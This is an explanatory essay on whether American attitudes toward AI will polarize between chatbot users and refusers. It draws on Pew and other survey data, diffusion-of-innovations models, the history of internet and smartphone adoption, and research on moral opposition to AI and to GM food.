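# Will attitudes toward advanced AI polarize between people who use it and people who refuse it?

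## Adopters, refusers and what polarization would look like

Artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading quickly, and public opinion about it could split between people who use it and people who refuse it. If that happened, whether someone used a chatbot would be a good predictor of their views on data centers, regulation and AI in schools, and perhaps of whom they wanted as a friend. It is hard to tell whether opinion is moving in that direction, because large numbers of Americans have started using AI, but the public as a whole has not come to like it more.

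*Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew Research Center study by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, found that 49% of US adults used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT in February 2026, and 24% used one every day. Four months later, 52% of adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Only 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Young adults are among the heaviest users, yet Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited, a majority for the first time.

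Concern about AI rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since, according to Pew Research Center, even though the share of adults who use ChatGPT grew from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Perhaps the new users kept their worries and no camps are forming. Or perhaps camps are already forming because users warmed to AI while everyone else soured on it. Those opposite shifts would have canceled out, so the national average can't show which explanation is right.

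### Late adopters and refusers

The standard theory of how a new practice spreads comes from the communication scholar Everett Rogers. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983) sorts people only by how early they adopt a practice compared with everyone around them. Adoption dates tend to follow a bell curve, which Rogers divided at the average date and at set distances from it, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). Innovators are the first 2.5%, who adopt more than two standard deviations before the average. Early adopters are the next 13.5%, followed by the early majority (34%) just before the average date, the late majority (34%) just after it, and laggards (the last 16%). These shares follow from the shape of the bell curve, so any innovation that fits it, AI or otherwise, has 16% laggards by construction.

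How fast the curve rises depends on how people perceive the innovation, and Rogers singled out five attributes:

- relative advantage: it seems better than what it would replace;
- compatibility: it fits people's values, past experience and needs;
- complexity: it is hard to understand or use, which slows adoption;
- trialability: people can try it on a small scale first;
- observability: other people can see the results.

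Chatbots have high trialability, since anyone with a phone can try one in a minute. Compatibility is the attribute to watch, because a free trial does little to overcome an objection based on belief. Rogers's example of an incompatible innovation was contraception in countries where religious belief discourages it.

Rogers's five categories leave out people who never adopt, as he acknowledged, which makes the 49% figure hard to interpret. If every adult eventually uses chatbots, today's users are almost exactly the innovators, early adopters and early majority, whose shares add up to 50%. If use stops at 70% of adults, seven in ten eventual adopters already use chatbots, and they include much of the late majority. Nobody can tell how many of today's non-users will eventually start using them until adoption levels off.

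Rogers also distinguished three ways people end up not using an innovation. Active rejection means considering it, perhaps even trying it, and deciding against it. Passive rejection means never really considering it. Discontinuance means giving it up after adopting it, either for something better or out of disenchantment. Quitting was common in the farm studies he drew on. In one from Ohio, the discontinuance rate ranged from 14% among innovators and early adopters to 40% among laggards.

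A refuser is a non-user who has decided against AI, either by actively rejecting it or by quitting after becoming disenchanted. People who don't use AI because they lack interest, access or need are not refusers, and there are many of them. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten chatbot non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots. An adopter uses AI tools regularly and by choice. A reluctant user uses them while disapproving of AI or feeling pushed into it.

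Laggards adopt a technology late, whereas refusers have decided against it and may never change their minds. Rogers once confused the two. In 1954 he interviewed 148 Iowa farmers about weed sprays, chemical fertilizers and other products that agricultural scientists recommended. One farmer had rejected all the chemicals, saying they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields. Rogers thought this irrational and scored the man as a laggard. From 1972 on, the US government banned DDT and several other farm chemicals. Looking back, Rogers called the same farmer a "superinnovator" in organic farming.

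He called the habit of mind behind such mistakes pro-innovation bias, the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation, and soon. *Understanding Technology Adoption* (Straub, 2009), a review of the main theories in the field, found that they all share this bias and treat non-adoption as a failure of the process. An analyst with this bias would count every AI refuser as a future user, and some surely are.

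### Polarization, sorting and dislike

People use "polarization" for at least three different things. One is opinion polarization, in which a population's views move away from the middle and toward opposite ends. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *Has the American Public Polarized?*, defined it as the middle losing to the extremes, and found no evidence that this had happened to the American public at large. He did find sorting, in which people's views increasingly align with the group they belong to. He wrote for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats had largely disappeared, while the middle still existed but was not welcome in either party.

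To illustrate the difference, suppose that out of 100 people, 50 use AI and 50 do not, while 50 approve of AI and 50 disapprove. These totals stay fixed, and only who holds which view changes.

| | Users who approve | Users who disapprove | Non-users who approve | Non-users who disapprove | Gap in approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sorting | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 points |
| Partial sorting | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 40 points |
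| Complete sorting | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 points |

The national total would show a 50 to 50 split at every level of sorting, from none, where knowing whether people use AI doesn't help predict their opinion, to complete, where it predicts their opinion perfectly.

Real surveys are most likely to find partial sorting, and it is easy to read too much into it. If 70% of users and 30% of non-users approve of AI, a user and a non-user picked at random have a 58% chance of disagreeing (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% if there were no sorting. This 40-point gap can also arise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose there are 50 users and 50 non-users, and half of each group approves. If ten disapproving users quit and ten approving non-users sign up, approval becomes 70% among users and 30% among non-users.

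Opinion can also polarize without sorting. Suppose that 60 of the 100 start out undecided, with 20 on each side, and that some years later only 10 are undecided, with 45 on each side. Opinion has polarized, but if users and non-users split in the same proportions, they haven't formed opposing camps.

Not everyone accepts that the distinction matters much in practice. Alan Abramowitz, another political scientist, replied to Fiorina in *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013) that sorting and polarization are "two sides of the same phenomenon", and that the American electorate had undergone both. He may be right about the parties, where he could point to forty years of change. There is no such record for attitudes to chatbots, and since it is arithmetically possible for one process to occur without the other, it is safer to measure each separately.

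The remaining sense, affective polarization, is dislike and distrust of people because they belong to the other group. Someone can hold moderate views on every issue and still loathe the other side, as the political scientist Shanto Iyengar and his coauthors say in a passage quoted in *What About Affective Polarization?* (Fiorina, 2024).

Polarization between AI users and refusers would not require political parties either. In *Divided by the Vote*, Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley (2021) used surveys and experiments to study the identities that formed around Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They found that "Leaver" and "Remainer" were common identities that were personally important to people and cut across party lines. The analogy is limited because a referendum makes every voter pick one of two sides on a single day, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

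### Signs of an identity camp

An identity camp is a group whose members share a view, see it as part of who they are, and judge outsiders by it. Four signs would suggest that users and refusers had become identity camps.

The easiest sign of polarization to look for is a large and growing gap between the attitudes of adopters and refusers. On its own, such a gap is weak evidence of polarization. Dog owners like dogs more than other people do, but people don't see that difference as a worrying social division.

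Polarization would also require views to correlate across questions, so that a person's answer about AI in medicine predicted their answers about AI in art, schools and government. Someone who wants AI to find new drugs but hates its use in illustration is judging case by case, which members of a camp tend to stop doing.

Self-identification is a stricter test. People would have to describe themselves as users or refusers of AI and feel that the label mattered, the way many British voters still called themselves Remainers after the Brexit referendum. A person can not use a chatbot for years without giving it much thought or seeing themselves as a refuser.

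The last element of polarization is dislike of the other side, such as not wanting a refuser as a colleague or trusting a neighbor less after learning that she uses ChatGPT. *Brexit as an identity* describes deep emotional attachment in Britain to the labels Leaver and Remainer, as well as animosity and discrimination toward people on the other side.

Ordinary opinion surveys can reveal a gap in attitudes between people who use AI and people who refuse it, and the better surveys can show whether views on one AI issue predict views on others. Measuring whether people identify as users or refusers, and whether they dislike the other group, requires questions written for that purpose. Without those questions, researchers may be tempted to infer the rest from a gap alone.

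### How surveys measure use and attitude

Even the gap depends on who counts as a user. If only chatbot users count, 51% of US adults are non-users. But 60% of all adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. So at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot, and many of them presumably think of themselves as people who don't use AI. The 49% who use chatbots are not all adopters either, since the question did not separate willing use from use under pressure at work.

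Comparisons over time are also difficult. Pew's figure for chatbot use in 2024 was 33%, but that year it asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and it asked only those who had heard of them. In 2026 it asked whether people use chatbots now. The older wording counts anyone who tried one once, so the change in wording probably doesn't explain the rise, but it makes the size of the rise harder to measure.

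Wording matters even more for attitudes. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one, but the share of positive answers varied widely. In Pew's survey, where people could say they were equally concerned and excited, 9% gave the positive answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll that asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% did. Questions without a middle option push people with mixed feelings to pick a side, which can make a hesitant public look polarized.

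Roser used only probability samples, which are drawn at random from the whole population, and left out opt-in web panels, which anyone can join, because opt-in panels can give misleading results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew put the same question to a probability sample, 3% did. Opt-in panels carry an extra risk for research on refusers, since people who volunteer for online surveys are unlikely to be the ones most wary of new technology.

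Probability samples can miss people who refuse AI, too. Pew recruits its panel by mailing randomly chosen addresses, and it interviewed 189 of the 5,119 people in its February 2026 survey by telephone. But the cumulative response rate was 3%, counting everyone who ignored the letter, declined to join or dropped out as a nonrespondent. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use and other traits. If some people avoid both pollsters and chatbots because they distrust institutions in general, weighting may not correct for their absence.

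Sampling error also limits how small a change anyone can detect. Gottfried and colleagues give a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points each for chatbot users and non-users in the February survey. That makes the margin about 3 points for the gap between the two groups, and about 4.4 points for a change in that gap between two such surveys. A gap that widened by two points a year would take more than two years to exceed that margin.

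The largest mismatch is that the dispute concerns advanced AI, while most survey items concern the AI that people already know. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what type of AI first comes to mind, 29% of adults named chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Some items do concern the future. Asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 40% of adults expected it to be negative, 16% positive and 31% equally both, while 13% were unsure. Presumably many of them were picturing a better chatbot. Their views could change considerably once AI means something else to them, such as a system that does their job.

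### Four forecasts

Refusal may fade as use spreads, if most of today's non-users are just late adopters. It may instead become part of refusers' moral identity, in which case better products wouldn't change their minds. People could also split along party lines, although in early 2026 Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to use chatbots (49% and 50%). Or most people may keep using AI while worrying about it, without dividing into camps.

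## The view that refusal fades as use spreads

The simplest forecast is that AI refusal is temporary. If AI keeps getting easier to use and more useful, while life without it gets more awkward, too few refusers will remain to form a camp, even if no one persuades them. The internet and the smartphone both followed roughly this path.

### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass put the idea into an equation. If F is the share of people who have already adopted a product, new adoption in each period equals:

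(p + qF)(1 − F)

The first bracket is the chance that someone who has not yet adopted will do so during the period. In it, p represents outside influence, such as advertising and news coverage, and q represents imitation, which counts for more as more people adopt. The second bracket is the share of people who have not yet adopted.

Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, which are close to typical estimates for consumer products. In the first period there is nobody to imitate, so 3% of people adopt. In the second, another (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.03) × 0.97, or 4.1%, adopt, bringing the total to 7.1%. Later periods work the same way.

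| Period | Adopted at start | Chance that a holdout adopts | New adopters | Adopted by end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 6% | 5.4% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 11% | 8.7% | 28.2% |
| 7 | 38.4% | 18% | 11.3% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 49.7% | 23% | 11.5% | 61.2% |
| 10 | 71.9% | 32% | 8.9% | 80.8% |
| 12 | 87.6% | 38% | 4.7% | 92.3% |
| 15 | 97.3% | 42% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

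The last column follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth slows at the end only because so few people are left to adopt. Each remaining holdout is more likely to adopt than ever, since almost everyone they know already has.

But this conclusion is built into the model. The equation has no term for people who never adopt or who quit, so F keeps rising toward 100% as long as p is above zero. Bass applied it to a product's eventual buyers, which excluded permanent refusers. If a forecaster adds a ceiling of 70% and keeps the same p and q, adoption passes 50% in period 9 and then levels off at the ceiling.

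### What happened to the internet's holdouts

Pew Research Center has tracked American internet use since 2000 and smartphone ownership since 2011. The table gives the share of adults without each, using the last smartphone survey of each year.

| Year | Not using the internet | No smartphone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 48% | |
| 2002 | 41% | |
| 2004 | 37% | |
| 2006 | 29% | |
| 2008 | 26% | |
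| 2010 | 24% | |
| 2011 | 21% | 65% |
| 2013 | 16% | 42% |
| 2016 | 12% | 23% |
| 2019 | 10% | 19% |
| 2021 | 7% | 15% |
| 2023 | 5% | 10% |
| 2026 | 3% | 9% |

The internet figures come from Pew Research Center's running fact sheet, and most of the smartphone figures come from its *Mobile phone ownership*. Pew switched from telephone interviews to web and mail in 2023, so small changes around that year may not be real.

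Most people who were offline in 2000 expected to stay offline. Lenhart (2000), in *Who's Not Online*, found that 32% of them said they definitely would not get internet access and another 25% said they probably would not. 54% thought the internet was dangerous, 51% felt they were missing nothing, 39% said it was too expensive, and 36% worried that it was confusing. Lenhart still guessed that internet use might match the telephone's 94% in about a generation, and it reached 95% in 2023.

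Responses were similar two years later. Pew Research Center's *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* (2003) reported that 42% of Americans were offline and that 56% of those did not think they would ever go online. That works out to about 24% of all adults. By 2011 only 21% of adults were offline for any reason, so some of the people who had not expected to go online must have changed their minds or died.

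Many of the non-users who said they would never go online had died, or would soon. Pew Research Center found that 71% of them were over 50 and 41% were over 65. They were also more likely than other non-users to be white, poor and rural. Most of the oldest non-users who survived had never come around. In 2000, 86% of people aged 65 and over were offline. Pew Research Center's *Offline Adults* found that 62% of people aged 77 and over, the survivors of almost exactly the same generation, were still offline in 2013.

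Many middle-aged holdouts eventually went online. Nearly everyone aged 65 and over in 2026 was between 39 and 64 in 2000, when roughly half of that age range was online. Now 89% of them are. Deaths among those who stayed offline explain some of the increase, but it is too large for them to be the main cause.

Imitation also seems to have worked more slowly than in the Bass example. Between 2000 and 2009, the offline share fell each year by about 7% of its previous level. The rate was about 11% from 2010 to 2016 and about 13% over the next ten years. It rose as holdouts became fewer, as Bass would predict, but never came near the example's 42%, even counting holdouts who died.

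Some non-users deliberately refused the internet. One in five non-users lived with someone who went online from home, and Pew Research Center called this group "Net Evaders". Some were proud of staying offline and saw internet use as a weakness. Others relied on workarounds, such as a business owner who had his wife print out his emails. Almost half of the Net Evaders expected to go online eventually. Nobody seems to have tracked whether the proud ones later did, but only 3% of adults are now offline, so there can't be many left.

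### Smartphones and the return of the basic phone

Smartphones spread faster, and their holdouts had more practical reasons. In *Part II*, a chapter of a Pew report on mobile phones, Smith (2012) asked people who had only a basic cellphone for the main reason they had not upgraded. The most common answer was price (37%), followed by not needing one (29%), while 9% found smartphones too complicated. Only 2% volunteered that they had definite plans to buy one. A year later, a majority of American adults owned a smartphone.

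Smartphone ownership has stayed at about 91% since 2024. The people who still have only a basic phone don't seem to form much of a movement. In 2026 they made up 12% of adults with household incomes under $30,000 and 1% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more, according to Pew Research Center. The share was similar among Republicans (5%) and Democrats (6%).

Basic phones have had a small revival among people who could afford a smartphone. Marketplace's *Why more consumers are ditching their smartphones for "dumbphones"* (2026) describes new companies such as Techless, which sells a phone with no social media or web browser. Mobile World Live's *Feature phones mount a comeback in US* cites a 2023 forecast by Counterpoint Research of 2.8 million basic phone sales that year, just over 2% of handset sales. Counterpoint linked the interest to younger consumers who wanted a break from their screens.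 Smartphone ownership has not fallen since then, so either very few people have switched or many of those who did kept their smartphones.

### How far AI has spread

By age, chatbot use in 2026 looks remarkably like internet use in 2000.

| Age | Used the internet, 2000 | Use chatbots, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 70% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 46% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 14% | 23% |
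| All adults | 52% | 49% |

The chatbot figures, from *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), are probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that refusal fades. If people refused AI mainly on principle, there would be no particular reason for refusal to follow the same age pattern seen among early non-users of the internet, many of whom found it expensive or confusing.

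Use has also grown quickly, both in Pew's surveys, where it rose from 33% to 49%, and in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked the same questions three times in 2025. The share of people who never used AI at work fell from 58% in April to 49% in August and 45% in November. The share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 42% and then 38%. Most of the change came before August, and NORC describes use as steady after that.

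*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey from May 2026 in which 65% of adults had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Oddly, that is more than the share who told Pew they ever use chatbots. The two surveys agree about ChatGPT (43% and 44%) but not about Google's Gemini, which 38% of adults had used according to Elon and 24% according to Pew. Perhaps some people count the AI answers in Google's search results as Gemini.

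### Are non-users uninterested or opposed?

Gottfried and colleagues asked about five possible reasons for not using chatbots, and lack of interest was the most common. This suggests that most non-users could drift into using them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
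| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

These answers are weaker evidence of indifference than they look. People could give several reasons, and more than half gave privacy as a major one, which is an objection to the product. The list of reasons in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) also leaves out moral objections, such as that chatbots exploit artists, waste energy or put people out of work. Someone who avoids chatbots for those reasons might well have ticked "not interested" because it was true and no other option was closer. Pew's 60% therefore includes an unknown number of refusers.

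Non-users' plans don't settle the matter either. Two-thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40%, or about a fifth of all adults, who said they were "not at all likely" to. But they may not hold to this. In 2000, a third of offline Americans said they would definitely never get internet access.

### Why adoption might stop short

The internet and the smartphone are also somewhat convenient examples, because people remember them for having succeeded. The argument that holdouts always come around leaves out failures such as 3D televisions, which manufacturers gave up on. Choosing precedents from successes builds in the pro-innovation bias that Rogers warned about, and even careful researchers can slip into it. In 2003 Pew Research Center attributed much of the resistance to the internet to a "general misconception" of what it had to offer,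 but some of those people had looked at the internet and not wanted it.

Even successful technologies can level off well below 100%. Home broadband reached 77% of American adults in 2021 and was at 78% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Only 57% of adults in households with incomes under $30,000 have it, against 92% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Cost and the option of getting online by smartphone must both be part of the explanation, and neither has much to do with principle. If chatbot use leveled off at 75%, the remaining quarter could be mostly people who find search results or a grandchild's help good enough.

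Adoption can go backward. The share of American households with a telephone fell during the Great Depression, when people could no longer afford the monthly bill, while radio ownership rose from 46% in 1930 to 82% in 1940. Pew Research Center used this contrast to explain why internet use was unsteady, because people paid for a radio once but had to keep paying for a telephone or an internet connection. Basic chatbots are free, so a recession would probably not drive many people away. But free products are also easy to stop using, because people don't feel guilty about wasting a subscription.

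### The rise in non-use in summer 2026

One survey did find a decline in AI use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks a panel of adults how often they used or interacted with AI in the past month. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share answering "never" rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July, while the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%.

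A change in wording can't explain this, because the question was the same both times. A change in who took part is also unlikely to explain it, since 1,241 of the 1,320 people interviewed in the summer survey had taken part in the spring.

Chance is harder to rule out, but it is not a very good explanation. Weighting makes a survey less precise, and Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67, so its 1,320 interviews carry about as much information as 790 from a simple random sample. Non-use rose by 5 points, and the margin of error for that change is just under 4 points if the spring survey was about as precise. That calculation treats the two surveys as separate samples, which overstates the error when most of the respondents are the same. The fall in near-daily use is also evidence against chance, as is the rise in the unweighted number of non-users from 195 in the spring to 253 in the summer.

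So reported use probably fell, but someone who skipped a month has not necessarily quit AI. Summer holidays may have contributed, though non-use rose most among people aged 65 and over (from 25% to 34%), few of whom work or attend school. People may also have become less willing to admit using AI. Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, so AI was becoming less popular in at least one respect.

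The panel's general view of AI did not worsen between the spring and the summer, though one might expect it to have done so if disenchantment were driving people away. In the spring, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 39% in the summer, a difference well within the margin of error. Among non-users, the negative share rose from 46% to 54%, as it would if unhappy users had joined them, but each survey included so few non-users that the margin of error on that change is about 12 points.

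Internet adoption stalled in a similar way, staying between 57% and 61% of adults from late 2001. Pew Research Center wondered whether adoption had peaked or whether as many people were leaving as joining. Former users had risen from 13% of non-users in 2000 to 17% in 2002. Most had left because of practical problems such as a broken computer, and 63% thought they would probably or definitely return. By 2005, 68% of adults were online, so the stall had not marked a ceiling. One bad summer for AI is much weaker evidence of a ceiling than that stall was.

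### Use can spread without approval

Even if nearly everyone ends up using AI, they won't necessarily approve of it. The long Pew series measure how many people went online or bought a smartphone, but not whether they were glad they did. People use social media heavily, for example, and still complain about it.

There are already signs of this with AI. Only 36% of chatbot users told Pew Research Center that they enjoy using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount. A quarter of users, or about 12% of all adults, enjoy it not too much or not at all. Users were more likely to find chatbots useful than enjoyable, with 61% saying chatbots help their productivity. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30, the heaviest users, are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm both society and themselves.

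The evidence therefore supports the fading view better on behavior than on opinion. If AI adoption follows the pattern of the internet, many of today's non-users will probably be using AI in ten years, although a minority may never use it and some of the oldest will die before they do. Some of the new users will be reluctant, particularly at work, where NORC links the growth of AI use to employers introducing the tools.

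## The view that refusal hardens into a moral identity

Early holdouts from the internet mostly had practical complaints, which weakened as the internet improved. A moral objection to using AI might not weaken in the same way, and people who hold it could go on refusing for decades.

### How a preference becomes an identity

Someone who dislikes the taste of lamb has a preference, which a good enough recipe might change, but better cooking doesn't address the moral conviction that it is wrong to kill lambs for food. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that people experience their moral convictions as matters of objective right and wrong that apply to everyone, and that these convictions are especially important to them. Psychologists have also found that preferences can turn into moral convictions, for example about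 eating meat.

Refusal would begin to harden into a moral identity when a person judges using AI to be wrong in itself. People who find a chatbot's writing dull may come back when it improves, but those who think AI companies stole the writing they trained their models on have no such reason to return. They may object even more as the models get better at replacing writers.

If refusal became a moral identity, evidence of AI's benefits would stop mattering. Psychologists call a value "protected" if people refuse to trade it off against other goods, especially money. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) gives the example of selling human organs, which many people would ban even if a market in organs made people better off on average.

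Finally, abstaining would become a signal of character. Refusing a useful tool means giving something up, which makes it believable evidence that a person means what they say. Sabine Zetteler, who runs a communications agency in London, compared avoiding AI to sending her staff to Milan by train when flying would be cheaper. In the BBC's *The people refusing to use AI*, she suggested measuring success by one's contribution to society and "how well you sleep". Other people may reward abstainers too, since *A Costly Co-Pilot?* found that people judge those who use AI for a task to have lower moral character. Someone who has built a reputation or self-image on abstaining would give it up by starting to use AI.

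### Evidence that people moralize AI

The best evidence that this process has begun is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues. In *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Heterodox Academy's announcement of a talk on the paper, Inzlicht describes the attitude in question as "a conviction that using AI is wrong, full stop".

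Their first study measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The headlines moralized AI at a level comparable to vaccines and genetically modified organisms (GMOs), though higher than either. Moral language surged after OpenAI launched its image generator DALL-E, and rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But headlines are weak evidence of what the public thinks, because editors write them and favor moral drama.

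The next three studies (2a, 2b and 3) asked representative samples of Americans about several applications of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed each one. Most opponents showed three marks of a protected value:

- consequence insensitivity: they would oppose the application however large its benefits and small its risks;
- quantity insensitivity: they thought a little of it was as wrong as a lot;
- universalism: they thought it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it.

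These results are easy to exaggerate because "most opponents" means most of a minority. If "most" is just over half, only about 3% of Americans morally object to the least opposed application. For the most opposed one, the figure is at most 44%. Inzlicht himself, introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), calls the moralizers a minority, though a loud one.

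In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but this was not true of a fourth application, apparently chatbots. The moral objection may therefore be weakest for the product people most often have in mind when they say they do or don't use AI.

The researchers also tested whether people have separate moral views about each application or one view about AI in general. A statistical model with a single underlying factor fit the answers best, meaning that people who moralized AI art also tended to moralize legal AI. This is probably the most important result for the forecast, because correlated views are one sign of an identity camp. But the answers could also correlate because the researchers asked the same questions about each application, and some people tend to agree with strong statements.

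For the fourth study, the researchers went back to participants from studies 2b and 3, after 75 and 573 days, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Each additional standard deviation of moralization in the earlier survey was associated with 42% less use of AI, which makes it hard to dismiss the survey answers as exaggeration. Still, the people in this study were mostly reluctant to use AI rather than unwilling to use it at all. On this estimate, someone one standard deviation above average, who would moralize more than about five in six participants, would still use AI more than half as much as the average person.

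None of these studies followed the same people's moral views over time, so they can't show that refusal is hardening. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) offers some evidence by comparing two waves of a survey, one from before the boom and one from after, about seven uses of AI such as hiring and decisions on releasing prisoners. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%, while "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. Strong opposition grew, but the reasons may have been practical, such as doubts about reliability.

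### The precedent of genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food is the obvious comparison with AI, and the psychologist Yoel Inbar has worked on both. In 2013 Scott, Inbar and Rozin surveyed Americans on genetically engineering plants and animals. After excluding people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves, they had 803 respondents, and 64% were opposed. Among those opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". These absolute opponents made up 46% of the sample, although scientists overwhelmingly considered the technology safe.

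A later survey found even more absolute opposition in Europe. The shares below come from *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019).

| Country | Do not oppose | Oppose, depending on risks and benefits | Oppose regardless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

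This opposition has lasted and has influenced the law. By 2015, eight European countries had used a clause in European Union rules to ban particular GM crops. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025), Inbar, Scott and Rozin report that opponents who object regardless of the consequences find the issue more personally important than other opponents and are more willing to engage in activism.

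Yet opposition to GM food, though broad and apparently fierce in surveys, doesn't seem to have divided the public into camps. In France, hardly anyone supports GM food. Opinion is more evenly divided in the United States, but many people there seldom think about the subject. Scott and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 54% of Americans said they knew "very little" or "nothing at all" about biotechnology. There is no everyday word for a person who opposes GM food, and few people would know whether their neighbor does.

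Attitudes toward AI could develop differently from attitudes toward GM food because using AI is more deliberate. People often eat GM ingredients without knowing, so eating them reveals little about a person. But people choose to open a chatbot, or to announce that they never use one.

### Is absolute opposition just talk?

In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein criticized the survey question behind these figures, arguing that people who claim to ignore consequences are wrong about themselves. They compared the question to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal "no matter how great the benefits". Nearly everyone would say yes, but only because they can't imagine any benefits, and their objection is based on the harm to children.

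Gray and Schein then reanalyzed the GM food data. They found that the link between beliefs about risk and support for restrictions was somewhat stronger among absolute opponents (a standardized coefficient of 0.56, where zero would mean no link) than among other opponents (0.41). If absolute opponents really ignored consequences, their beliefs about risk should have had little to do with how strongly they favored restrictions.

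Scott and colleagues also asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, as a comparison, and 72% of respondents were absolute opponents, a larger share than for GM food. Americans have not split into hostile camps over dolphins, and presumably many of the 72% would reconsider if the alternative were a famine. The question seems to measure strong disapproval of almost anything, so a majority of "absolute" opponents is less alarming than it sounds.

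However, the link between perceived risk and opposition could run in either direction. Someone who already thinks GM food is wrong will readily believe that it causes cancer. Inbar, Scott and Rozin answered their critics in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*, but more analysis of the same survey was unlikely to settle which way the link runs. Trying to change people's minds is a better test. Inbar and colleagues reported in 2019 that moral opposition to GM food responded to arguments that countered the moral objection. If AI is similar, refusers might respond to AI companies paying artists even if they ignored a faster chatbot.

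### What refusers object to

Refusers mention particular wrongs, often the same few, and seldom say that AI is wrong regardless of the consequences.

Many of the objections concern art and labor. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports interviews with 15 queer artists, most of whom refuse to use generative AI. They objected to companies training models on artists' work without consent, and to AI's effects on creative labor. Only one made a living primarily from art, so protecting their own income can't be the whole explanation. Better rules on consent would not fully satisfy them either, which fits the idea that a moral objection can outlast its original cause. However, these artists came from a web form posted on Reddit and Twitter, so they can't be treated as typical non-users.

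Environmental objections are also common. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons that scientists who write code gave for not adopting AI tools. The environment came up 25 times, the training and business practices of AI companies 24 times, and general mistrust of AI 13 times. One scientist who objected on environmental grounds would still use AI, but only "if I am desperate".

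A third group of worries is about skill. Sierra Hansen, who works in public affairs in Seattle, told the BBC that people who give simple tasks to ChatGPT are letting it do their thinking. The last group is about authenticity. Zetteler quoted a line she had read: "why would I bother to read something someone couldn't be bothered to write". Some institutions take a similar view. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods*, a French literary prize ruled out an acclaimed 2026 novel amid accusations that AI had generated much of it.

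Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralized AI usually justified their opposition in practical language. One interpretation is that they make the moral judgment first and find the practical reasons afterwards. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies to AI the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people make moral judgments by fast intuition and then look for arguments to defend them. This fits rather well with what Florence Achery, who runs yoga retreats, told the BBC. She first thought AI was "soulless" and learned about its energy use later.

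But a reason people find after they have already objected can still be a good one, and some people clearly weigh the details. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026) quotes a social media user who avoids making AI art because artists will probably suffer most from it, but who would accept other uses if people disclosed them. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) asked Americans about 100 uses of AI and found that their moral judgments followed a systematic pattern. A researcher writing in Scientific American also reports that the more people learn about how AI art is made, the less morally comfortable they are with it.

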